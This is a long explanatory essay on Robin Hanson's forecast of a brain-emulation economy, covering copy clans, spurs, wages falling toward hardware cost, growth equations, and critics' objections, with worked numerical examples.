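# Copy clans in Robin Hanson's emulation economy

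## Brain emulations, copy clans and the claim that a few will dominate

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the signal processing of one human brain, and so behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that if people could make them cheaply, emulations would do most of the world's paid work, their pay would fall to about the cost of running them, and most of them would be copies of very few people. He first argued this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, then developed it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which he revised in 2018. He calls an emulation an "em", though in 1994 he used the word "upload". He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk also titled *The Age of EM*.

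### From brain to program

Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. Someone who doesn't know how the program works can study its behaviour and write a replacement, or write an emulator that makes the new machine act like the old one and run the program unchanged. In Hanson's talk *The Age of Em*, emulating a brain takes three technologies: cheap parallel computers, a scan fine enough to record which cells of which type connect to which, and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its state and sends signals on. The builders must understand cells, but they don't need to understand how billions of cells together produce a lawyer's skills. This distinguishes emulations from intelligent software that programmers design from scratch, and Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before such software reaches human level.

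*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a program that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A program that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. The distinction matters commercially in Hanson's story because an employer who takes on a copy of a good lawyer is paying for that lawyer's judgement in cases nobody has written down.

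Emulating a human brain remains a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit fly brains, but no method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. Working out what a neuron does from its structure alone is also still unsolved. Hanson guesses that the three technologies could be ready within roughly a century.

### What follows from being a file

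The most important feature of emulations is that they can be copied. Anyone with blank hardware and an emulation's file can produce a second mind with the same memories and skills, and the two diverge from that moment. Copies also serve as backups. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes, so an emulation in an accident would lose a few minutes of memory rather than its life. But copying also makes theft worse than kidnapping. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, they might put millions of copies to forced labour.

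An emulation runs faster on more processors, and Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. His typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences about eighty years (he rounds this to a century) in one calendar month. A retired emulation can run at a hundredth of its working speed for a hundredth of the cost.

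Each human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but Hanson told Gizmodo that one well-trained emulation could become a billion good lawyers. If the training costs a million dollars and is split among a million copies, it comes to one dollar per copy.

Under Hanson's assumptions, nobody can edit an emulation much. In his talk, he treats emulations as black boxes. An operator can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down a mind, but can't transfer one person's musical skill to another. His book allows a limited set of tweaks. Employers must therefore choose among whole people, faults included. Minds also become less flexible with experience, and after a century or a few centuries of subjective life, even a good worker loses out to younger copies and retires.

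### Originals, clans, spurs and subsistence

The human whose brain is scanned is the original. All the emulations descended from that original, including copies of copies, make up a clan. Hanson expects clans to matter as institutions as well as family trees. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes a description of the copy clan as "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation".

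A spur is a copy that exists for one short task, often an hour or so, and then ends or retires. In Hanson's example, a plumber splits into a thousand copies whenever he is ready for work. Each does a two-hour job, and only one goes on to the next day. That one remembers twenty years of two-hour working days, but across all the copies, the plumber has spent more than 99 percent of the time working. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, even though they lose whatever they learn on the job.

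A subsistence wage for an emulation is pay that just covers the hardware, energy and support that keep it running. An emulation earning this wage need not live in hunger or squalor, since a virtual feast costs next to nothing. The wage per calendar year depends on the emulation's speed. An emulation at a thousand times human speed costs about a thousand times as much to run and does a thousand times as much work.

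Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), asked whether Hanson's near-subsistence wages meant 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. A reply under the review, apparently from Hanson, guessed that 10 percent would be typical. Hanson's chapter summary gives a much looser bound, with almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs. The difference matters because a clan can save only what it earns above its running costs.

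### The scenario and how Hanson gets to it

In Hanson's account, the first scans turn a few people at the peak of their careers into files sometime in the next century or so, probably destroying their brains. As Slate Star Codex explains it, an employer who needs a thousand programmers can then find one very good programmer and copy her a thousand times. Because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, wages fall towards the cost of running an emulation while total output soars. Hanson's working figure is an economy that doubles every month. Trillions of emulations live in a few hot, dense cities, and most of them spend most of their time working in virtual offices.

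Humans can no longer earn wages, but they start out owning all the capital, and those with enough of it live very well on the returns. Hanson says that those who own little beyond their ability to work, and have no insurance or sharing arrangement, run out of money and starve. After a year or two of calendar time, which a typical emulation experiences as a couple of thousand years, another kind of economy takes over.

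The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), called the monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim", citing zoning, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks. He may well be right, but the claims about wages and copies could still hold. They require that the number of workers can grow faster than the economy, which is easier when the economy grows slowly.

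Hanson assumes cheap emulations and then applies standard academic results, mostly from economics, to one area of life after another. His main tool is supply and demand, which assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. His wage forecast also assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson states both of these further assumptions in a passage that Caplan quotes in another post at Econlib.

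Hanson offers the result as a forecast of what would happen if people did the least to avoid it. "If you don't like it, change it," he told an audience. He is not entirely detached, though. In 1994 he argued against trying to delay uploads, saying that total wealth would rise and that a late transition would probably be more sudden and more unequal. The book's closing chapters also recommend speeding up research on cell models. Still, he can predict low wages without wanting them, and the forecast should be judged on its economics.

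Slate Star Codex makes a more damaging objection to the method. Hanson often reasons that a more competitive future will settle on more efficient institutions. The engineer John Watkins used the same kind of reasoning in a list of predictions published in 1900, when he wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. This objection weakens the more elaborate parts of the book, such as government by prediction market, more than it weakens the prediction that wages will fall, because a small number of willing copies could start that fall without any reform of institutions.

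Hanson doesn't claim much certainty. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10 percent allowing for the chance that they don't. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports on the blog Computational Complexity that Hanson puts the odds of such a world at one in a thousand. The figures probably measure different things, since a forecast can be useful in a world that never matches it closely.

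### A few dozen, a few hundred or a thousand

Hanson's estimate of how many people's copies would dominate has grown more than tenfold since 1994, when he wrote that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the labour niches. This would happen if scanning a brain cost far more than copying a finished emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. In either case, the first emulations would have a lead in experience and reputation that later ones could hardly close.

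Hanson later wrote on Overcoming Bias that he expected most of "trillions or far more" emulations to come from a few hundred well-known clans. He repeated "few hundred" in his talk and on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. By then he described the clans' originals as the most productive humans, no longer simply the earliest. In the book's scenario, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages.

These figures probably differ because they are round guesses and Hanson's guess changed. They also measure different things, which could in principle explain the difference. The essay's figure is about who fills the jobs, the blog post's is about how many emulations exist, and the book's is about pay. If every emulation earns about the same for the same amount of work, as Hanson expects, then a clan's wages depend on how much computing its working members use, and a clan with many slow members could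 be huge and still earn little. A few hundred clans might therefore hold most of the population while it took a thousand to account for most of the wages.

Reason's review of Hanson's book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, puts the total number of brains that would ever be uploaded at a few hundred to a thousand. That is a stronger claim than saying a thousand clans would take most of the wages. Hanson also writes that big clans would discriminate against small ones, so he evidently expects some less successful originals.

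Even if there were a thousand dominant originals, they would be only about one in eight million of the people now alive. Their clans could be equal or very unequal in size. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that probably no single clan would hold more than a third of the total. That limit alone would allow three clans to hold practically everything, which would be very different from a trillion emulations split equally among a thousand clans, with a billion in each.

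### What "dominate" could mean

Caplan objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginal and robots as dominant. Suppose, he writes at Econlib, that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets. Nobody would call them marginalised, however few they were. He sees humans in the age of em as being in the same position, with emulations dominating them no more than workers dominate shareholders. The disagreement is partly about words, but it shows that "a few clans will dominate" is ambiguous. The claim can be about population, wages, values, wealth or political control, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another.

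Population is harder to use as a measure of dominance than it seems, because a clan's size can change within a day. The plumber's clan has a thousand members during working hours and one at midnight. The total also depends on whether a mind running at a thousand times human speed counts once or a thousand times, and on whether an emulation counts as a person at all, which Hanson takes for granted and Caplan does not. Measuring wages avoids most of these problems, because it is clear whether an employer has paid. But near subsistence, emulations spend almost all their pay on hardware and power, so a clan could earn a large share of the world's wages and have very little left.

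Values can become common without any single clan spreading them. Hanson expects typical emulations to be workaholics who think a hard life is well worth living, and a thousand unrelated clans could all have that temperament. The members of one enormous clan could also, in principle, diverge until they agreed on little.

Hanson and Caplan seem to disagree about wealth. In a shorter assessment at Econlib (2016), Caplan expects humans to keep most of it, whereas Hanson expects their share to fall while the total they own rises fast. Both could be right for a while, since the human share starts at 100 percent and can fall a long way while remaining a majority. Reason expects this comfortable period to be short, with resources flowing to firms that emulations control.

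None of these automatically brings political control. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson quotes McCluskey's point that farmers became a large part of the world's population without meddling much in the politics of hunter-gatherers. Hanson largely grants this about internal affairs, but replies that whenever the old culture's values have blocked something the new economy needed, the new economy has won. The disagreement is therefore about what emulations would need from humans, such as fresh brains to scan, and whether humans could stay united in refusing it. As for control of the emulations' own cities, Hanson thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate and that one vote per emulation would work badly.

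These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A city has 1,000 residents, of whom 900 are copies of one accountant and 100 are retired humans. Each copy earns $1,000 a year and spends $990 of it on hardware, energy and support. After ten years, ignoring interest, each copy has saved $100 and the clan owns $90,000. The humans own the computers, the power station and the land, worth $9 million together. The clan is then 90 percent of the population and earns all the wages, but holds just under 1 percent of the wealth. The copies would win any election in which they agreed with each other if each resident had one vote, but would lose whenever the humans agreed if each dollar of wealth carried one vote.

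## Why wages would fall to the cost of running a copy

The accountants in that invented city keep $10 of every $1,000 they earn. Hanson expects most emulations to live on margins not much wider than this. His oldest argument for this is about a single lawyer.

### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, and she would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy started from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could earn a lawyer's wages, so her decision would depend on whether those wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

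If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, though, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original herself or an outside investor who takes on part of the risk. Copying can therefore continue without a benefactor as long as lenders expect to be repaid.

Her feelings about copies matter too, since she may enjoy their company but dislike the competition. Still, at some expected income she would make another copy. That income is her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a mind agrees to work or to let someone copy it. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she and her copies, who share her preferences, keep making more copies. Each copy is another lawyer looking for work, so pay falls until it reaches her reservation wage.

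Suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year. A copy's hardware, power and loan repayments come to $1,500, and she wants at least $5,000. When pay has fallen to $20,000, most human lawyers have left the trade, but she is still copying herself because each copy earns four times what she asks. She stops at $5,000. Contracts are now so cheap that people commission far more of them, so there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction of them are her. (Hanson counts wages per piece of work, so a slow lawyer who accepts $3 an hour can lose to a fast one who wants $5.)

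So far, the argument has brought pay down only to $5,000, not to $1,500. Hanson distinguishes these two floors. The values limit is the wage at which almost no capable upload thinks another copy worth making. The subsistence limit is the wage below which a worker would become so unproductive that she couldn't afford even the poorer life. Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence pay, and he relies on selection for low reservation wages to bring pay down the rest of the way.

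Hanson also expects the fall in wages to take time. People learn most of a job from the people they work with, and the first uploads would have mostly human colleagues working at human speed. Without good bodies, uploads would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors' jobs. In a trade that no upload yet knows, a copy would borrow to learn it whenever the pay exceeded its minimum plus the cost of training. Wages might fall later in trades that depend on originality, because a million copies of one person tend to think alike.

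### Why a few willing minds are enough

Hanson accepts that most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. Their refusal would do little to raise wages, because a single willing emulation could fill every post by copying itself. In a human labour market, a job that hardly anyone will take has to pay well, since each willing person can fill only one post.

However, Hanson specifies in a footnote that there must be enough willing minds that "they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high". A sole supplier has a reason to stop copying early, because each new copy lowers the pay of all her existing ones. The Cournot model, the standard economic model of rivals who each choose how much to supply, gives an idea of how many are needed. Suppose that when lawyers' pay drops by 1 percent, employers hire 2 percent more of them. A single clan that controlled its own numbers would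 earn most by holding pay at twice its reservation wage. If two clans with the same reservation wage chose their numbers independently, pay would settle about a third above that wage. With ten clans, it would be about 5 percent above.

So "a few" could mean as few as ten clans, provided they don't agree to restrict their numbers. Such an agreement would be hard to keep because a clan that broke it could fill the market as fast as factories could deliver hardware, a much bigger temptation than a human union member has to work through a strike. The calculation also assumes that each clan can limit its own copying, which depends on whether its members would cooperate. If they wouldn't, even the members of a single clan might compete with each other until their pay fell to the reservation wage.

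### The wage formula

Hanson later replaced the reservation wage with a list of costs. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, he says that once factories can make emulation hardware quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

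The hardware cost is what it costs to rent and run enough computing power for one emulation. Suppose this is $1,000 a year, that training a lawyer costs $1 million a year when spread over her career, and that a rival clan will enter the market if it can earn $50 a year per copy above its costs. The wage then depends mainly on how many copies share the cost of training.

| Copies in the job | Hardware | Training per copy | Payoff for competing | Yearly wage |
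|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | $101,050 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $50 | $2,050 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $50 | $1,051 |

An emulation in a common job earns close to the cost of the hardware it runs on. A rare specialist can earn a hundred times as much, but nearly all of that pays for its training.

The payoff for competing is the hardest term to estimate. If two clans both pay for training and then undercut each other, pay can drop until it covers only hardware, and neither clan recovers its training costs. A second clan that expects this will stay out unless it also expects an extra payoff, and if it stays out, the first clan can set its own price. In 1994 Hanson compared this to software, which companies sell for well above the cost of one more copy because they must recover the cost of writing it. In a job for which only one original has a real gift, the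 payoff might be far more than $50.

The number of scanned people matters because more originals, and more tweaks to their emulated minds, make it more likely that each job has several candidates of nearly equal ability. The best candidate then can't charge much more than the others. Hanson's estimate that wages would be within a factor of four of hardware cost assumes a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful tweaks. In the invented example, the wage drops below four times the hardware cost once the job employs about 340 copies.

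The cost of running a copy while it rests could use up much of that factor of four. A copy that works eight hours and rests for sixteen has to earn three times its hourly running cost for each hour it works, while a spur that ends after eight hours has to earn only the hourly cost itself. An emulation could therefore be paid several times its hardware cost for each hour of work and still have little to save. The factor is probably best read as meaning that wages would be a small multiple of cost, rather than the hundreds or thousands of times cost that human pay might represent.

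Pay would also become more equal between jobs. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson argues that wage premiums for being clever, healthy or good-looking would mostly vanish, because the most skilled emulation could be as plentiful as any other. Employers who now use fewer lawyers because they cost more than janitors would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Hanson also expects wages to take a larger share of world income even as each worker's pay falls, because there would be so many more workers.

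### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reaches falling wages by another route. He takes a standard model of economic growth and adds machines that can do a person's job. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1 percent more labour adds about a quarter of a percent to output. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output.

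Machine intelligence enters through the definition of labour:

L = H + U

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines that can replace humans one for one, as emulations could. Computer hardware can either make each worker more valuable, as M, or compete with her, as U. Both kinds have the same price, P.

Under competition, a worker earns her marginal product, the extra output from adding one more worker, which in this model is αY/L. While hardware is expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H. Pay then rises with output per person, roughly as it has since industrialisation. But the hardware price P keeps falling, and eventually a unit of hardware earns as much doing a person's job as it does as an ordinary computer. After that, investors fund whichever use pays more until both pay the same. This gives the arbitrage condition Y_L = Y_M, where Y_L and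 Y_M are the marginal products of labour and computers.

What hardware has to earn depends on its price:

Y_M = (I − ln′P) P

I is the interest rate, and ln′P is the proportional rate at which the price changes, which is negative when hardware gets cheaper. With interest at 5 percent and prices falling at about 35 percent a year, someone who buys a $1,000 machine needs it to bring in about $400 a year: $50 to replace the interest she could have earned elsewhere and $350 to cover the machine's loss of value. The wage must equal this yearly cost, so it halves whenever the price of hardware halves, as long as interest rates stay steady.

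The last equation includes neither the level of technology nor any of the exponents. Better technology makes the economy bigger, so it can employ more machine workers, but each still earns only what its hardware costs.

Hanson's example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a rate of about 0.347 a year. Before machine workers exist, the economy grows at

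(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

or 4.3 percent a year. Once they exist, labour grows with hardware instead of with the human population, so its 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

Growth is now 45 percent a year, and output doubles in about 18 months instead of 16 years. Over two years, output grows about two-and-a-half-fold and the workforce almost fivefold, so output per worker halves. Economists call an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, if population grows until typical income is near subsistence. *The Age of Em* describes the same pattern in its chapter *Variations*, where median wages fall along with computing costs and the population, weighted by speed, grows faster than the economy.

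In the simple model, machines become able to do every job all at once. Hanson also considers a version with a continuous range of jobs, where humans have a larger advantage in some than in others. While computers do a small share of the jobs, human wages rise because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Once computers do most jobs, human wages can fall. So wages could still fall even though they have risen for two centuries as machines improved.

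The growth figures depend on generous assumptions, including that factories produce capital instantly and that capital never wears out. The fall in wages requires only that investors keep buying machine workers for as long as those workers earn more than they cost.

The model supports Hanson's forecast of falling pay, but it can't be used to test his claim about clans. It represents machine workers by a single number, U, and treats them all as identical, so a billion copies of one accountant would produce the same wage as a billion emulations of different people.

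### Reluctance, force and jobs for humans only

Reluctance to be copied would keep wages up only if nearly everyone with useful skills shared it. Hanson told io9 that he expects some emulations to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. One such emulation, if competent, would be enough to lower pay in its trade to the cost of hardware. Reluctance would matter more at the start, when there might be only a handful of scans and the lawyers willing to be copied might be mediocre or expensive. Legal limits on copying could keep pay up for longer, but only where governments could enforce them.

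Enslaving emulations wouldn't raise the price of their labour either. Owners would compete to rent out their emulations' labour, and the rent would fall to the cost of hardware, just as a free emulation's wage would. Hanson points out that supply and demand set the price of labour but don't determine who owns the labourer. He adds that high wages attracted slavers in the past, and that slavery earns owners little when wages are near subsistence.

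Some people who doubt other parts of Hanson's forecast accept his claim about wages. Caplan (Econlib, 2011) agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, though humans would also have income from capital. He summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who saw population growth as a source of wealth. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, thinks Hanson gets the "straightforward economics" right but expects human behaviour to complicate the result.

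Human wages might escape this fall if there were work that only humans could do. Hanson's growth paper allows for such work. Some people, for instance, might pay for the status of being served by a real human. If these jobs kept labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of dropping to zero, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages would then rise with output, by roughly 30 percent a year on Hanson's figures, while the pay of machine workers would keep halving every two years. Emulations wouldn't benefit, because by definition they couldn't take those jobs.

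*What will remain for people to do*, a paper about artificial intelligence, lists this kind of preference among three reasons why paid human work could survive. Another is that people may want a human to make moral judgements. The third is comparative advantage, the idea that a worker who is worse at everything can still gain by doing what she is least bad at. Barnett (2025) replies in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees a job but not decent pay.

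A small example shows why he is right. In an hour, an emulation can draft ten contracts or cook five meals, and a human can draft one contract or cook one meal. The emulation gives up two contracts for each meal it cooks and the human gives up only one, so the human has a comparative advantage in cooking and should cook. But if an hour of the emulation's time costs 10 cents, it can supply meals at 2 cents each. No customer will pay the human more than that, so she earns at most 2 cents for an hour's work, which produces one meal.

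### Scarce land, scarce capital and scarce chips

Barnett's own argument, written for the research group Epoch AI, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. He uses an equation like Hanson's, in which output equals A L^a K^b, where A is technology, L is labor and K is capital. From this he derives a wage of a A L^(a−1) K^b. Adding workers lowers the wage, while adding capital or improving technology raises it, so wages depend on how fast the workforce grows compared with capital and technology.

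Barnett thinks that in the short run, AGI workers could multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's stock of computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. Yet AGI could also speed up construction and invention, so he thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because investors can't make more land and technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He stresses that even then, people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

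More capital has meant higher wages since the Industrial Revolution, but AGI could lower them even though it is also capital. In Hanson's model, the same hardware raises wages when it serves as a tool and lowers them when it does a person's job. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a form of capital and still finds that it lowers wages if it is a perfect substitute for labour. Adding more AI also lowers the rent that AI itself can earn. Investors in emulations would face the same problem, since each new copy would reduce what all the others earned until the hardware only just paid for itself.

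The effect on human pay then depends on how easily artificial labour can replace human labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) measures this with a number, ρ, which is 1 when the two are perfect substitutes. If other capital stays fixed and artificial labour does most of the work, adding more of it lowers human pay when ρ and capital's exponent in the production equation add up to more than one. If the exponent is a third, human pay falls when ρ is above two thirds and rises when it is below. The paper also finds that human labour income can survive almost complete automation if capital, or technology that makes people more productive, grows fast enough. An emulation would be about as close to a perfect substitute as anyone could build, at least for desk work, because it would have the skills and habits of a particular human worker.

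The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about human wages. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. As in Hanson's L = H + U, human and machine work on any task add together, though Restrepo lets the computing needed per unit of work differ from task to task. As computing expands, wages approach the value of the computing it would take to reproduce what the worker does, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Even so, he argues that if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, average wages would be higher with AGI than without it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a result between Hanson's and Restrepo's, with wages that stagnate in the long run. In that model, the economy shifts towards tasks that machines lack data on, which helps workers until the new work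 generates the missing data.

Restrepo and Hanson both tie a worker's pay to the cost of getting the same work from hardware, but they differ on how scarce that hardware is. Restrepo assumes that computing is scarce and has other valuable uses, so replacing a person can be expensive. In Hanson's economy, factories can always make more hardware at a price that keeps falling, and the wage falls with it. Current trends in chip prices favour Hanson, but his conclusion would not hold while demand for computing exceeded what factories could supply.

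Hanson later wrote, in *Brain emulation economies* (2015), that factories could make emulations as fast as they make machines, so the economy would avoid the diminishing returns that come from having too few workers. He also wrote that wages would quickly fall to emulation subsistence. These claims seem to conflict, because if workers and machines double together, each worker has as many machines as before, and pay shouldn't change.

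Wages would fall because each worker starts with much more capital than they would have once investors could buy copies. Suppose the yearly wage is $100 times the square root of the capital each worker uses, and labour and capital each receive half of output. At $250,000 of capital per worker, the wage is $50,000. If copies then become available at $2,500 each, investors earn the same return on copies and machines only when they have put equal amounts of money into both. They therefore keep adding copies until each worker has $2,500 worth of machines, which lowers the wage to $5,000. After that, the wage stays at $5,000 however many times the numbers of workers and machines double together, until hardware gets cheaper. Investors' annual return rises from 20 percent to 200 percent, which helps explain why Hanson expects such fast growth.

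The dispute over scarce resources matters less for emulations than for humans. Land and energy eventually run short in Hanson's account, though he thinks emulations would have enormous room to grow first. If electricity became scarce, employers would have to pay emulations more, but the emulations would spend the extra money on power. An invention that raised productivity would lift their pay above cost only until factories had built enough hardware for new copies to compete their pay back down. A human needs about the same amount of food no matter how cheap chips become, so the wage level could decide whether she can live on her pay.

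### What a subsistence wage would buy

In a comment on Caplan's critique at Econlib, a reader asked what all these emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Emulations would spend most of their pay on these, much as medieval peasants spent most of their income on food.

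The resemblance to peasants doesn't go much further. Virtual comforts would be cheap, and Hanson argues in the book that poor emulations would feel less shame, since nearly everyone around them would be poor too. McCluskey, reviewing Hanson, thought it at least as reasonable to call such emulations rich people with high living expenses. They would lack time and security. An emulation whose pay dropped below its running costs couldn't get by on cheaper food, so it would have to run more slowly, find someone to support it or stop. In 1994 Hanson wrote of copies that ran out of money and faced eviction from their own brains.

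Hanson also argues that poor lives are usually worth living. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, on Overcoming Bias, he recommends a documentary about Haitians who find joy amid disaster, and cites a survey that ranked Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico as the happiest places in the world. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty* (2017) also draws on surveys, and reports that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view that others have of it. This evidence doesn't transfer easily to emulations, because they would escape the hunger and disease that cause much of the misery of human poverty, but most of them might also lack the family and children that do much to make it bearable.

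Caplan thinks that Hanson overstates how well emulations would live, even on Hanson's own assumptions. Comfort and pain would both be cheap to provide, and Caplan asks why the emulations' creators wouldn't threaten them with pain. Hanson answers in the book that employers in advanced industries today almost never use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate such workers well. Caplan objects that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan believes that fear of execution made them work hard. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that slavery has been rare in history, that docile workers aren't especially productive today, and that Caplan concedes that Soviet and Nazi slaves usually produced little.

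Caplan's objection has some force, because today's employers can't delete a worker's memory and try a different threat on an identical copy. Hanson raised this possibility in his 1994 essay. He suspected employers wouldn't need torture to get the values they wanted, since people's values already vary so much, but he expected that "someone somewhere" would probably use it if it worked. An emulation might cost its employer the same whether or not it could quit.

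## Why most copies would come from a few originals

Wages could fall close to the cost of hardware with almost any number of clans. Ten clans might be enough to stop any one of them from holding pay up, and a billion clans of a thousand emulations each would also be enough. If a billion people were equally good at every job and equally willing to work for little, employers would have no reason to prefer one to another. Hanson therefore needs other reasons to expect most emulations to be copies of a few people. These concern ability, training, early arrival and familiarity, and he adds a statistical comparison with families, firms and brands.

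### One worker for every opening

The economist Sherwin Rosen studied a similar problem in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars". According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, Rosen noticed that the top people in many professions, from comedians to economists, earn far more than those just below them, even though most customers can barely tell the difference. He argued that a slight edge in talent can win most of the audience when customers don't regard two mediocre concerts as a substitute for one superb one, and when recording or broadcasting lets one performer serve millions for little more than the cost of serving a few.

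Most workers today can't become superstars in this way. The best surgeon in a city has limited hours, so the second-best surgeon has patients too. Copying would remove that limit from every job an emulation can do, because copies of the best surgeon could work in every operating theatre at once. The rewards would differ from those of Rosen's stars, though. A singer collects income from every copy of a recording, and each extra copy costs almost nothing to make. But every surgeon added to a clan would need as much hardware as the first, and competition would push surgeons' pay towards the cost of that hardware, so the winning clan would be extremely large but not necessarily rich.

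Competition between clans is harsher when pay is low. A human lawyer who is 3 percent worse than her rival can charge 3 percent less and hardly notice. But suppose an emulation's hardware costs $1,000 a year, and a copy from the best clan does 3 percent more work than one from the second-best. If the best clan accepts $1,000, an emulation from the second has to accept about $970, which is too little to pay for its hardware. The second clan survives in that job only if the best clan charges extra for being better, or if something else offsets the 3 percent difference.

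### How much better is the best?

The figure of 3 percent comes from Hanson. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the revised edition of his book, he assumes that ability at a task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height. The best of 10 billion people would then be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average, or 6.45 according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. (A standard deviation measures how widely people vary.) On average, the second-best person would be only 0.147 standard deviations below the best, and the third-best would be 0.075 below the second. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the gap between the best and second-best is almost the same, about 0.15.

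The gap between the best person and the second-best is small because there are billions of people to choose from. Far out on a bell curve, each further step up in ability excludes most of the people who remain, but someone is nearly always close behind the best. Hanson uses the spread of today's wages to estimate what the gap means for productivity. By this estimate, the best person in the world at a task does four to five times as much as the median person, just over 3 percent more than the second-best and 5 percent more than the third. If the best clan used its whole advantage over the second-best for leisure, each member could take an extra 20 minutes off a day.

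Hanson considers this an underestimate, partly because age limits would shrink the pool of useful candidates. In a smaller pool, the best candidate is less exceptional but leads the runner-up by more. Among 1,000 people drawn at random, the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and leads the runner-up by about 0.3. By Hanson's conversion, that is a lead of nearly 7 percent, so the first few scans might differ more from one another than the eventual winners would.

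Jobs that combine several skills would also widen the gap. If output depends on the product of the skills, a person who is 20 percent better at each of four things does about twice as much work. Hanson's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.23 in the logarithm of productivity. If output were the product of four independent skills that each varied that much, the standard deviation would double. The best person would then do about 20 times as much work as the median person, and about 7 percent more than the second-best.

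The gap could be much larger if ability has a fatter tail than a bell curve, so that extreme values are more common. In a power law, the fraction of people above a given level falls in proportion to that level raised to a negative power. The size of that power is called the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means greater inequality. If productivity had a tail exponent of 3, the best person would have an even chance of being at least 26 percent better than the second-best, and adding more people would not narrow the gap. Hanson cites fatter tails as another reason his figure is too low, but he does not quantify their effect. He also expects differences in wealth to add to differences in productivity. Over 11 years, each of the five richest people was on average about 10 percent richer than the next. If emulations' incomes differed by as much, the best worker could take roughly an extra hour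 of leisure a day.

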